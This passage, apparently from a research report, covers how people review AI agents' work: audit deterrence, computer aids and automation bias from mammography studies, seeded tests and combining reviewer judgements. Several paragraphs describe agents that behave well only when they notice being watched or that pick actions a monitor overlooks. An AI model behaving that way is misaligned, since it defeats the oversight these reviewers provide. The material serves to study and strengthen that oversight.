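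It is less clear that audits could deter an AI system. Bodkin and colleagues predict this only for human staff, and the reasons people respond to audits may not apply to an agent. To be deterred, the agent would have to consider the chance of an audit when choosing what to do and prefer to avoid the consequences. Penalties in training can make a behaviour less common without either condition, because training changes the model directly. But if a company audits a deployed agent and never uses the result to change it, the audit will not affect the agent's later behaviour.

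Deterrence would also do little to prevent honest mistakes. The agent that deleted the tax settings thought they were leftover test data, so it had no reason to expect an audit to find anything wrong. At most, the prospect of an audit might lead it to check more carefully before deleting any file.

The case for deterrence is stronger when an agent knowingly does something its developers would forbid and has aims that extend beyond the current run, such as remaining in use. The timing of audits would then matter as well as their frequency. If reviewers watched only some runs live, the agent might notice signs of being watched and behave well only then. Choosing runs from the records afterwards would avoid this problem, because the agent would have no such signs when it acted.

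As with shortcuts in training, deterring misconduct would require the chance of being caught to exceed the gain divided by the penalty. If people read one random action in a million and recognise 40% of the bad ones they read, the penalty would have to be more than 2.5 million times the gain. A monitor that sends suspicious actions to reviewers raises the chance of being caught for those actions, but an agent that knew what the monitor overlooks could choose one of those actions instead. A later penalty also wouldn't matter much to an agent that could achieve all it wanted in a single irreversible act.

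## Cues, checks and computer aids that direct attention

Software can point a reviewer to the parts of a trajectory that deserve a closer look. A red outline around the command at step 23 might well have led the programmer to the deleted tax settings. But an outline also suggests that everything outside it is safe. If the tool had outlined a harmless network request instead, the programmer might have been less likely to find the deletion than with no tool. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from breast screening, where radiologists were using such software long before AI agents existed.

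### Red boxes on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks the places on a medical image that are most likely to contain disease. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues tested how such marks affect a search for rare cancers. They trained 24 volunteers to recognise one kind of cancer and showed each of them 5,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained it. A red box, standing in for the software's mark, surrounded the cancer in 60 of those 100, appeared elsewhere on the breast in 20 and was absent from the other 20. About a quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box. The volunteers also did a shorter session in which half the mammograms contained cancer.

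| Position of the box | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Around the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Elsewhere | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box | 25.8% | 1.7% |

In a separate experiment, 24 people who never saw a box missed 10.2% of the cancers at 2% prevalence. By comparison, volunteers with the simulated software missed boxed cancers roughly half as often and unboxed cancers more than twice as often. Because the software failed on 40 of the 100 cancers, these volunteers missed 11.5% overall, slightly more than people without it. This comparison is rough, since the groups were different and the volunteers with boxes saw five times as many images.

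Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to overreliance on the software, but some reliance was reasonable. Of the 1,250 mammograms with a box, 6.4% contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of the 3,750 without one. Volunteers who noticed this difference would have been searching for a much rarer target when there was no box, and people miss more targets when they are rarer. The difference may also explain why a misplaced box did less harm than no box. About 1.6% of the boxed mammograms had a cancer outside the box, three times the share among those with no box. Alternatively, some volunteers may have answered "yes" because of the box without seeing the cancer, since they did not have to point to it.

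When volunteers had to look for a range of growths, some cancerous and some benign, the software no longer seemed to make them miss unmarked cancers. When targets were rare, volunteers without the software missed 20% of the cancers. With the software, they missed 3% of cancers inside a box, 16% when there was no box and 24% when the box was in the wrong place. But false alarms were much more common with the software. Volunteers wrongly reported a growth in 32% of healthy mammograms without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% in the experiment without software.

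### How many targets a tool has to mark

Let A be the share of targets that reviewers miss without a tool. With the tool, let B be the share they miss among the targets it marks, and C the share they miss among those it does not. If the tool marks a share m of all targets, reviewers who use it miss mB + (1 − m)C of them. This is less than A when

m > (C − A) / (C − B)

In the search for a single kind of cancer, people missed 10.2% of cancers without a tool, 5.6% of those the tool marked and 25.8% of those it left unmarked. A tool would therefore have to mark at least 77% of the cancers to reduce misses, leaving aside misplaced boxes. This threshold may rise as the tool improves, because people have more reason to trust a tool that seldom misses anything and may then overlook more of the cancers it leaves unmarked.

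Experts show the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI support. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI. If correct marks reduced misses to 10%, an invented figure, the formula would give these readers a threshold of 63%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so readers in a real clinic might behave differently.

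### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The British readers seem to have accepted the AI's silence. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the AI gives a wrong answer. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a category for each mammogram, from clearly normal to highly suspicious, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

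Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Real products probably make fewer wrong suggestions, and no patient depended on these readings, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy would drop in hospitals.

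Relying on a tool might also affect how people work without it. Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the centres began using it routinely. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI's marks, but the procedures were not randomly assigned, so differences in patients or season could also explain the drop.

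### Showing the marks after a first look

One way to limit automation bias is to have people reach their own verdict before they see the tool's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with simulated software and volunteers without medical training. In the first experiment, the software's boxes either appeared with the mammogram or were available on request after a first answer. In the second, they appeared either with the mammogram or automatically after the first answer. A tenth of the mammograms contained cancer.

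| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| First | With the mammogram | 26% |
| First | On request, after a first answer | 32% |
| Second | With the mammogram | 29% |
| Second | Always, after a first answer | 21% |

Optional boxes failed mainly because volunteers asked for them on only 34% of mammograms. Volunteers asked about equally often whether or not a cancer was present, so they were not saving the boxes for the cases where they needed them. They did raise fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%), probably because they saw fewer misleading boxes.

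Boxes that always appeared after the first answer gave the best result, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But the improvement came almost entirely from mammograms where the box was in the wrong place. Volunteers did no better on cancers without a box. With a correct box, they missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

The improvement with misplaced boxes is also not very reassuring. Volunteers spent only about half a second on their second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so they can hardly have searched the image again. Kunar thinks they probably assumed the software had seen something they had missed. If so, they changed their answer to "yes" and were right by luck. In a clinic, such an answer might still lead to further tests that find the cancer. But a programmer who becomes suspicious of the wrong command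 might check only that command, find it harmless and approve the run.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Modern AI has done much better in real screening than the boxes did in these experiments. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In AI-supported screening, software first scored each woman's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

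About 90% of the women in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, radiologists would do 900 + 2 × 100 = 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, a saving of 45%. The trial measured 44%. The table combines the final results with detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial, as given in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

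| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers with about half as much reading and without more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its main purpose.

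The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. On these averages, most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

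### Why the trial went better than the experiments

Each woman in the standard group had two readers and most women in the AI group had one, so extra readers cannot explain the gain. It must have come from the information the software gave the radiologists or from how it sorted the cases. The trial changed both at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

Other trials suggest that the software's advice can help by itself. In a Korean study covered by the same meta-analysis, a single radiologist read each mammogram, and detection rose from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 with AI support. In a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, detection rose by only 4%, which could be due to chance. According to the meta-analysis, these results should not be averaged with those of the large trial, because the AI had a different role in each.

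Sorting could also help by changing how common cancer is in each group. Suppose the 10% of women with the highest scores include 90% of those with cancer. If eight women in 1,000 have cancer, about 7% of the high-score group has it, compared with less than 0.1% of the rest. A radiologist who knows that a case has a high score has good reason to search longer and accept weaker evidence of cancer. But the same radiologist may look less carefully at a case with a low score. If that happened in Sweden, it did not cause a clear rise in cancers found between screenings.

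The largest difference is probably the quality of the software. Kunar and colleagues made theirs fail on 40% of the cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software used in the Swedish trial correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening finds and about half of those that appear between screenings. Software that marks enough of the cancers radiologists would otherwise miss can increase the total number found, even if radiologists look less carefully elsewhere.

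Dembrower and colleagues used a different safeguard in the Swedish study that tested AI as a replacement reader. In one arrangement, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case above a set risk score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore add cases to the discussion, but automation bias could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a case with a low score during the first reading. This arrangement does not save the radiologists any work.

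### A passing test as a signal of safety

Automated tests are a simple computer aid that programmers have used for decades. A failing test points to a problem, and a passing test, like a mammogram without a box, suggests there is nothing to find. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of the 36 programmers had two tasks with correct code, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure. In the tasks with a visible failure, the tests failed and a comment explained the fault. Programmers had to fix these failures because they could not finish a task until its tests passed. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

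Many programmers relied on the tests anyway, and the group resolved only 39% of the silent defects. One programmer said they had assumed the solution was correct because the supplied tests passed. Another noticed that the supplied example did not include a mixture of capital and small letters, tested this separately, and found the defect.

Programmers who were more skilled in the programming language resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect.

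After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done on a fuller assessment. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They checked about as often in both halves, going beyond the compulsory test in about 92% of tasks, but their later checks were better aimed and they more often understood what the results meant. Practice could account for some of the improvement. The feedback may also have revealed that the study contained traps, as one participant suspected.

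A visible failure had a less dependable effect. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task after the failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful, and that one success is enough to undo this.

The numbers are too small to establish that. Only six people contributed to the 9.1%, and the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 41%. Also, if the explanation is right, the effect should wear off and people should return to their usual level. But 9.1% is well below the roughly 39% of silent defects that programmers resolved when the defects came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks. Chance, or something about those six people and their tasks, probably explains part of the gap. Even so, it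 would be unwise to rely on an agent's obvious mistakes to keep its reviewers alert for hidden ones.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If wrong advice misleads people, a tool could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients for severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each illness had its own treatment. An AI model estimated the likelihood of each illness separately.

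The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". They used the patients' true diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, and also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers would withhold the prediction.

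| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the additional unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left out needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they had no AI. They did this even though they had confirmed in advance that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the illness.

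Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the model's silence as "no", or that the illnesses it did mention came to mind more easily. If clinicians had read silence as "no", unneeded treatments should also have fallen below the level without AI, but they did not. The percentages in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.75 without AI and 0.43 when the model deferred, which suggests that clinicians became worse at telling who needed treatment as well as more hesitant to treat. But these rates are very uncertain, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed.

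A real tool would probably do worse than this one, because it has no access to the true diagnosis. It has to use its own confidence to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will sometimes show a confident mistake. Familiarity with AI might reduce the problem. When the model deferred, the share of needed treatments that clinicians left out was higher than without AI by two percentage points among those who had used AI tools at work, and by 13 points among the others. But the group that had used AI tools also included more physicians and more older people, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

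### Showing two answers instead of one

A tool could also show uncertainty by offering more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small language model, was least confident. The questions tested knowledge, careful reading and the detection of deception. Some people answered alone, and others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

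Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller increase could be chance. People therefore gained mainly by adopting correct answers, and the study gives little evidence that the second answer helped them catch the model's mistakes. They tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

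These participants were members of the public working on hard questions, and experts might have been better at judging between the two answers. But physicians had a similar difficulty in a trial that Sánchez describes. They scored 76% on diagnostic problems with the help of GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output quickly. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in a moment, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, tools that point a reviewer to a particular command should help more than tools that label a whole trajectory safe.

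Xu and colleagues also tried having the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve detection of deception. For example, the model might divide a question about a gardening conversation into smaller questions about gardening, so nobody would be asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A summary organised around the agent's assigned task could fail in the same way. "Date function repaired" and "all tests pass" are both correct answers to questions about the task, but neither would lead anyone to check the tax settings.

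### Tools for reviewing agents' work

The table applies these findings to tools for reviewing trajectories, using the example of the tax settings.

| Design | What the programmer would see | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mark irreversible actions | "Step 23 deleted a file that existed before this run" | Tests of marks on medical images |
| Show changes outside the task | "One changed file is unrelated to dates" | Radiologists found a tumour when told what to look for |
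| Link the summary to the raw record | "No line of this summary covers step 23" | None from a direct test |
| Say what the tests cover | "Three tests passed; none used the tax settings" | Dissanayake and colleagues propose this but did not test it |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the monitor's | A request to approve or reject, then the monitor's flags | Kunar's test on mammograms |

None of the experiments in this section tested these designs on agents' trajectories, so the last column shows only how plausible each one is.

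Marks for irreversible actions should follow fixed rules where possible. If a tool marks every deletion of a file that existed before the run, a reviewer knows that no unmarked action deleted such a file. If an AI model instead marks the actions it judges dangerous, an unmarked action could be safe, or the model could have misjudged it. The agent mistook the tax settings for leftover test data, and a similar model marking its actions might make the same mistake.

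However, a fixed rule can mark too much. Suppose that agents delete 2,000 files and one deletion is harmful. If the tool marks every deletion, only one mark in 2,000 will indicate a problem, and reviewers will soon learn to ignore the marks. If 1,900 of the files are temporary ones that the agents created during the same run, excluding them raises the share to one in 100. The tool would still mark the tax settings. Fixed rules also need usable information, such as the name of a deleted file rather than a numbered click in a browser.

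To show changes outside the task, the tool needs a definition of what the task includes. The programmer could name the relevant folders in advance, or software could trace which files the date function uses. Both methods will sometimes be wrong, since a proper repair may require a change somewhere unexpected. Listing every changed file, with the expected ones grouped together, would be safer than hiding files based on how the tool classifies them.

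Links from a summary to the record let a reviewer check what the summary includes, but they don't show what it leaves out. For that, the tool would also need to list the steps that the summary doesn't mention. The list might be long for a run of forty steps, so it could start with steps that changed or deleted something. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small but consequential errors even when the display gave both steps and summaries, so giving reviewers access to the record is unlikely to be enough.

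Asking for a verdict before showing the monitor's flags protects the reviewer's judgement only if they have read something first. A reviewer who expects the flags may approve at once and wait for them. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew the software's marks would follow. The tool could instead ask a question that requires reading, such as which files the agent deleted and why.

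All of these designs might draw attention away from other kinds of harm, but how much that matters depends on how well reviewers do without them. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. Suppose a tool marked some of the dangerous commands, and testers rejected half of the marked ones but approved all the unmarked ones. By the formula for m, the tool would still reduce misses overall if it marked more than (100 − 86.4) / (100 − 50), or about 27%, of the dangerous commands. Reviewers who already catch most problems have far more to lose from a tool that leaves some dangers unmarked. However, the formula counts every miss equally, and a tool that helps people catch many small deletions could still be harmful if it led them to overlook one stolen password.

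## Testing and supporting the reviewers

To find out whether a tool helps reviewers, an organisation needs to know what share of harmful actions they catch with and without it. It can't learn this from ordinary work, because nobody counts the harmful actions that everyone missed. It can measure the share with a seeded test, in which somebody places a known problem in the normal workflow and records whether reviewers catch it.

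### How a seeded test works

Suppose an organisation wants to know how often its reviewers would notice a deletion like that of the tax settings. It collects 50 wrong deletions, perhaps from past incidents, and has experts confirm that each was harmful. It writes each deletion into the record of an otherwise harmless run and puts that record in the ordinary review queue without telling the reviewers. Software logs whether they report the deletion. Afterwards the organisation shows the reviewers which records were tests and what they missed. It also has to withdraw the altered records, so that nobody tries to restore a file that still exists or trains a model on a false record.

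If the reviewers catch 20 of the 50 deletions, their estimated hit rate is 40%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. The hit rate is q in the sampling formulas, and without this test an organisation would have to guess it. To interpret the hit rate, the organisation also needs the reviewers' false alarm rate on harmless runs.

Tests take up reading time. If five of the 50 trajectories a team reads each week are seeded, the team loses a tenth of its real reviewing. After a year it would have 260 results, enough to estimate the hit rate to within about six percentage points.

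### False weapons in real luggage

Many countries require airports to run seeded tests. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells screeners who report it that the threat was fictional. In the United States, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check each screener's results every month and retrain those who fall below a target, according to *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (Government Accountability Office, 2016). At many European airports, screeners who miss the minimum must also pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the airport in that study caught 88% of the projected threats.

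US clinical laboratories have a similar duty. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they must analyse test samples, whose correct results they have not been told, alongside patient samples or face sanctions.

A testing programme can still fail to produce usable figures. Software problems kept projection switched off for long periods on some of TSA's new X-ray machines, and some older machines could not upload their results. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and GAO judged the national data too incomplete to describe trends. TSA also uses the results to adjust its pictures, for example by replacing one that almost everybody spots with a harder one. This keeps the test demanding, but the hit rate may then fall only because the pictures have become harder. To compare one year with the next, an organisation would have to keep some of its seeded problems the same.

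### Whether testing improves detection

Tests can measure how many real targets people find, and can also help them find more. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. About half of the 102 students also saw 50 test displays scattered through one session. Each test display contained a T and was followed by feedback. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in that session than in a session without tests, and raised hardly any false alarms in either. Scattering the tests worked about as well as showing them in a single burst.

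The improvement did not spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every test contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter in ordinary displays but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often in tests and did not examine more of the display overall, which may explain why they improved only on that letter.

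The tests seem to work mainly by making targets more common. In the first experiment, the added displays raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. In a fourth experiment, some students received no feedback, and tests still helped them find the letter that appeared most often. Students who received feedback found 75% of the targets, compared with 68% for the others. But those figures include sessions without tests, in which neither group received feedback, so the groups may have differed in ability.

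Research cited in the same paper found that screeners in real airports detected more threats where projection was in use than where it was not, though the airports may have differed in other ways. The screeners also said projection made the work more engaging. A few tests without feedback may do little to improve detection, since the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues still missed many of the cancers planted in their normal work.

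If the results of the letter experiments carry over to reviewers, seeding deletions would make them better at finding deletions but no better at noticing a stolen password. Seeding a wider mix of problems might help with both. Screeners might learn to look for "weapons" in general after seeing varied guns, knives and bombs, but the researchers did not test this.

### Tests that look like tests

Riz à Porta and his co-authors asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. Screeners who learn to recognise such images could score well without becoming better at finding real weapons. The study doesn't show that they do this. The raters first had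 an hour's instruction on the flaws and could display a frame around the weapon, so they may have noticed things they would overlook at work.

A seeded deletion could look just as artificial. If the agent reads the tax file at step 30 after supposedly deleting it at step 23, an attentive reviewer will know that somebody has edited the record.

Reviewers may also hear that a test is under way. TSA staff regularly send people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. When a contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. TSA attributed the difference partly to the difficulty of keeping the local tests secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* describes a separate TSA team that tests several checkpoints at once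 and leaves after the first round, because it has no reliable way to stop word from spreading. If reviewers of AI agents share a chat channel, they could warn each other even faster.

Problems that nobody has thought of are harder to test for, and tests can omit even known dangers. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 kinds of attack through the lanes where pre-approved passengers receive lighter screening. The following year, one TSA office tested 30 scenarios, only one of which used such a lane. Its staff had chosen scenarios mainly by judging which procedures screeners tended to neglect. That is a sensible way to check whether screeners follow procedures, but a high score on such tests is weak evidence of how well they would detect other kinds of attack. For reviewers of AI agents, faults that customers or colleagues discovered after a review would make useful seeded problems, because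 reviewers have already missed them once.

Finding a weakness also helps only if someone fixes it. At a U.S. House hearing, a member of Congress quoted GAO's finding that, as of September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine security vulnerabilities that covert tests had identified since 2015.

### A measure for AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden entrance for attackers, across all their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both their monitors and their staff. Companies would give the results to the US government, publish them in safety reports, or both. Apollo Research has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by seeding faults into real trajectories, and the proposal would extend this kind of test to human reviewers.

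The proposal also covers important decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. Companies would plant flawed proposals from agents and report how many their staff reject. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway.

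A flaw would need to count as caught only if a person deals with it. Pistillo and colleagues would count flaws that "neither AI monitors nor human personnel identify", which, read literally, excludes any flaw that a monitor flags, even if no person sees it. Suppose a company seeds 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 160, its filters pass ten of those to staff, and staff recognise six. Under the literal reading, only 40 flaws (20%) were missed, but people dealt with just six, so 194 (97%) could still have done harm. The stricter definition would also count as missed the mass deletions that Anthropic's monitor flagged but no researcher saw.

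Companies could avoid the ambiguity by reporting the last stage each seeded flaw reached. They would also have to seed some flaws directly into the reviewers' queue. People read perhaps one trajectory in a million, so few flaws seeded at the start would reach them, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. A result of six out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

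A company could also improve its score by choosing flaws that are easy to find. Pistillo and colleagues want outside assessors to examine the companies' reports. Letting those assessors choose the flaws as well would make the scores harder to manipulate. The scores would probably still be too favourable, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### When voting increases misses

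When reviewers miss many problems, having several people judge each case and taking a majority vote can make matters worse, as Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average.

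Let p be the chance that one person correctly reports a cancerous cell. If three people judge it independently, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that the majority is right is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.489, the chance that a majority of three voters spots a cancerous cell is 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, so the share of cancerous cells missed rises from 51.1% to 51.6%. With seven voters, it would be about 52.4%. Voting helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below, and each extra pair of voters strengthens the effect. If each person missed only 30% of the cells, three voters would miss about 22%.

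The students' results followed this pattern. Epping and colleagues formed groups of up to seven by drawing judgements at random. Larger groups missed fewer cancerous cells when 25% or more of the cells were cancerous, but missed more when only 10% were.

Reviewers' judgements can also be combined by acting on any single report instead of taking a majority vote. If one report were enough to send a cell for further checks, three independent people with the students' miss rate would together miss only 13% (0.511³). But if each of them raised a false alarm on 5% of healthy cells, the group would raise one on 14%. Acting on any single report may be better than voting when harm is rare and serious, and somebody can check the reports with little effort.

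### When a second reader is worth the time

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of harmful actions would together miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% if their errors were independent. Usually they aren't, because some actions are hard for everybody to recognize as harmful. Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious, and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are obscure, and each misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% overall. But if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 1% of the obvious actions and 49% of the obscure ones, so the pair misses 25% of all harmful actions.

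A second reviewer also adds less when both reviewers have the same habits. Two reviewers who have spent months approving harmless runs may have grown lax in the same way. In the cell experiments, the rarity of cancer biased everyone in the same direction, so adding voters didn't correct the bias. Evidence on second readers in searches for rare targets is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which second readers reduced the effect of rarity and another in which they did not. In the English mammography trial, having the second reader work through the cases in a different order made no difference. Giving the second reader a different question should help more, and so should hiding the first reader's verdict.

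A second reading also takes time that the reviewer could spend on another trajectory. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions, and a colleague has already read trajectory A but nobody has read trajectory B. If A is harmful and the reviewers' errors are independent, there is a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) that the colleague missed the harm and the second reader will catch it. If B is harmful, its first reader has a 60% chance of catching it. The second reading of A is better only if A is at least 2.5 times as likely to be harmful as B, or would do correspondingly more damage. With the mixture of obvious and obscure actions, the 24% falls to 15%, so A would have to be at least four times as likely to be harmful. A team that can read 50 of the thousands of trajectories its monitors flag should normally read 50 different ones, and save second readings for those that look far more dangerous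 than the rest.

### Balanced feedback

Epping and colleagues also tested ways to correct the bias that rarity causes, in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged images of white blood cells. A third of the images were test cases with known answers, and participants received feedback and scores only on those. The researchers made either 20% or 50% of the test cases cancerous, while the share among the remaining images was always 20%. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

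When 20% of the cells in both sets were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. Feedback on test cases that were 50% cancerous reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together.

This happened even though the cells that mattered were cancerous no more often than before. But the balanced test cases also raised the overall share of cancerous cells that participants saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more cancerous cells. The distinction may not matter much to an organisation, since seeding harmful cases and giving feedback on them does both. It would matter more if reviewers had time for only a few seeded cases.

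### Recalibrating a group's judgements

The answers on test cases can also be used to correct reviewers' judgements afterwards. Epping and colleagues did this with a formula that converts a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The number β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. A computer chooses the values that best fit the known answers. For instance, α = 2 and β = 2.34 would raise 35% to 75% but 10% only to about 11%.

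Correcting each person separately made results worse when 20% of the test cases were cancerous. Individuals then missed about 60% of the cancerous cells but raised false alarms on only about 3% of the healthy ones. Groups of nine, whose corrected probabilities were averaged, still missed more than half of the cancerous cells because the averages were too low. About three quarters of the cells that the group gave a 29% to 43% chance of being cancerous were cancerous.

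The researchers then applied the formula again, this time to the group's averages. Misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms were about 3%. Groups of nine who answered yes or no under the same conditions missed 28%. The participants had evidently noticed more than their votes showed, and the probabilities preserved some of that information.

This method could not recover a deletion that none of the nine people noticed. It also depends on test cases that resemble the real ones, including in how often they are harmful. Suppose an organisation calibrates its reviewers on test cases, half of which are harmful, then applies the formula to real cases, 1% of which are harmful. A corrected probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 among the test cases. Among the real cases, the odds would be 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The organisation would have to adjust for this before deciding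 which cases to act on.

### Models trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them on new cells. The models largely repeated the labellers' mistakes. When 20% of the test cases were cancerous, models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed by the labels. Models trained on the recalibrated group probabilities missed the fewest. Every model's probabilities were less accurate than those in the labels it was trained on.

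A company that trains a monitor on its reviewers' verdicts should expect something similar. If reviewers rarely object to deletions, the monitor will learn that deletions are usually acceptable and then send the reviewers fewer of them. Correcting the labels before training would address part of the problem, but the experiment used only one type of cell, so it cannot show how well this works for long, varied trajectories.

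### Breaks, rotation and friction

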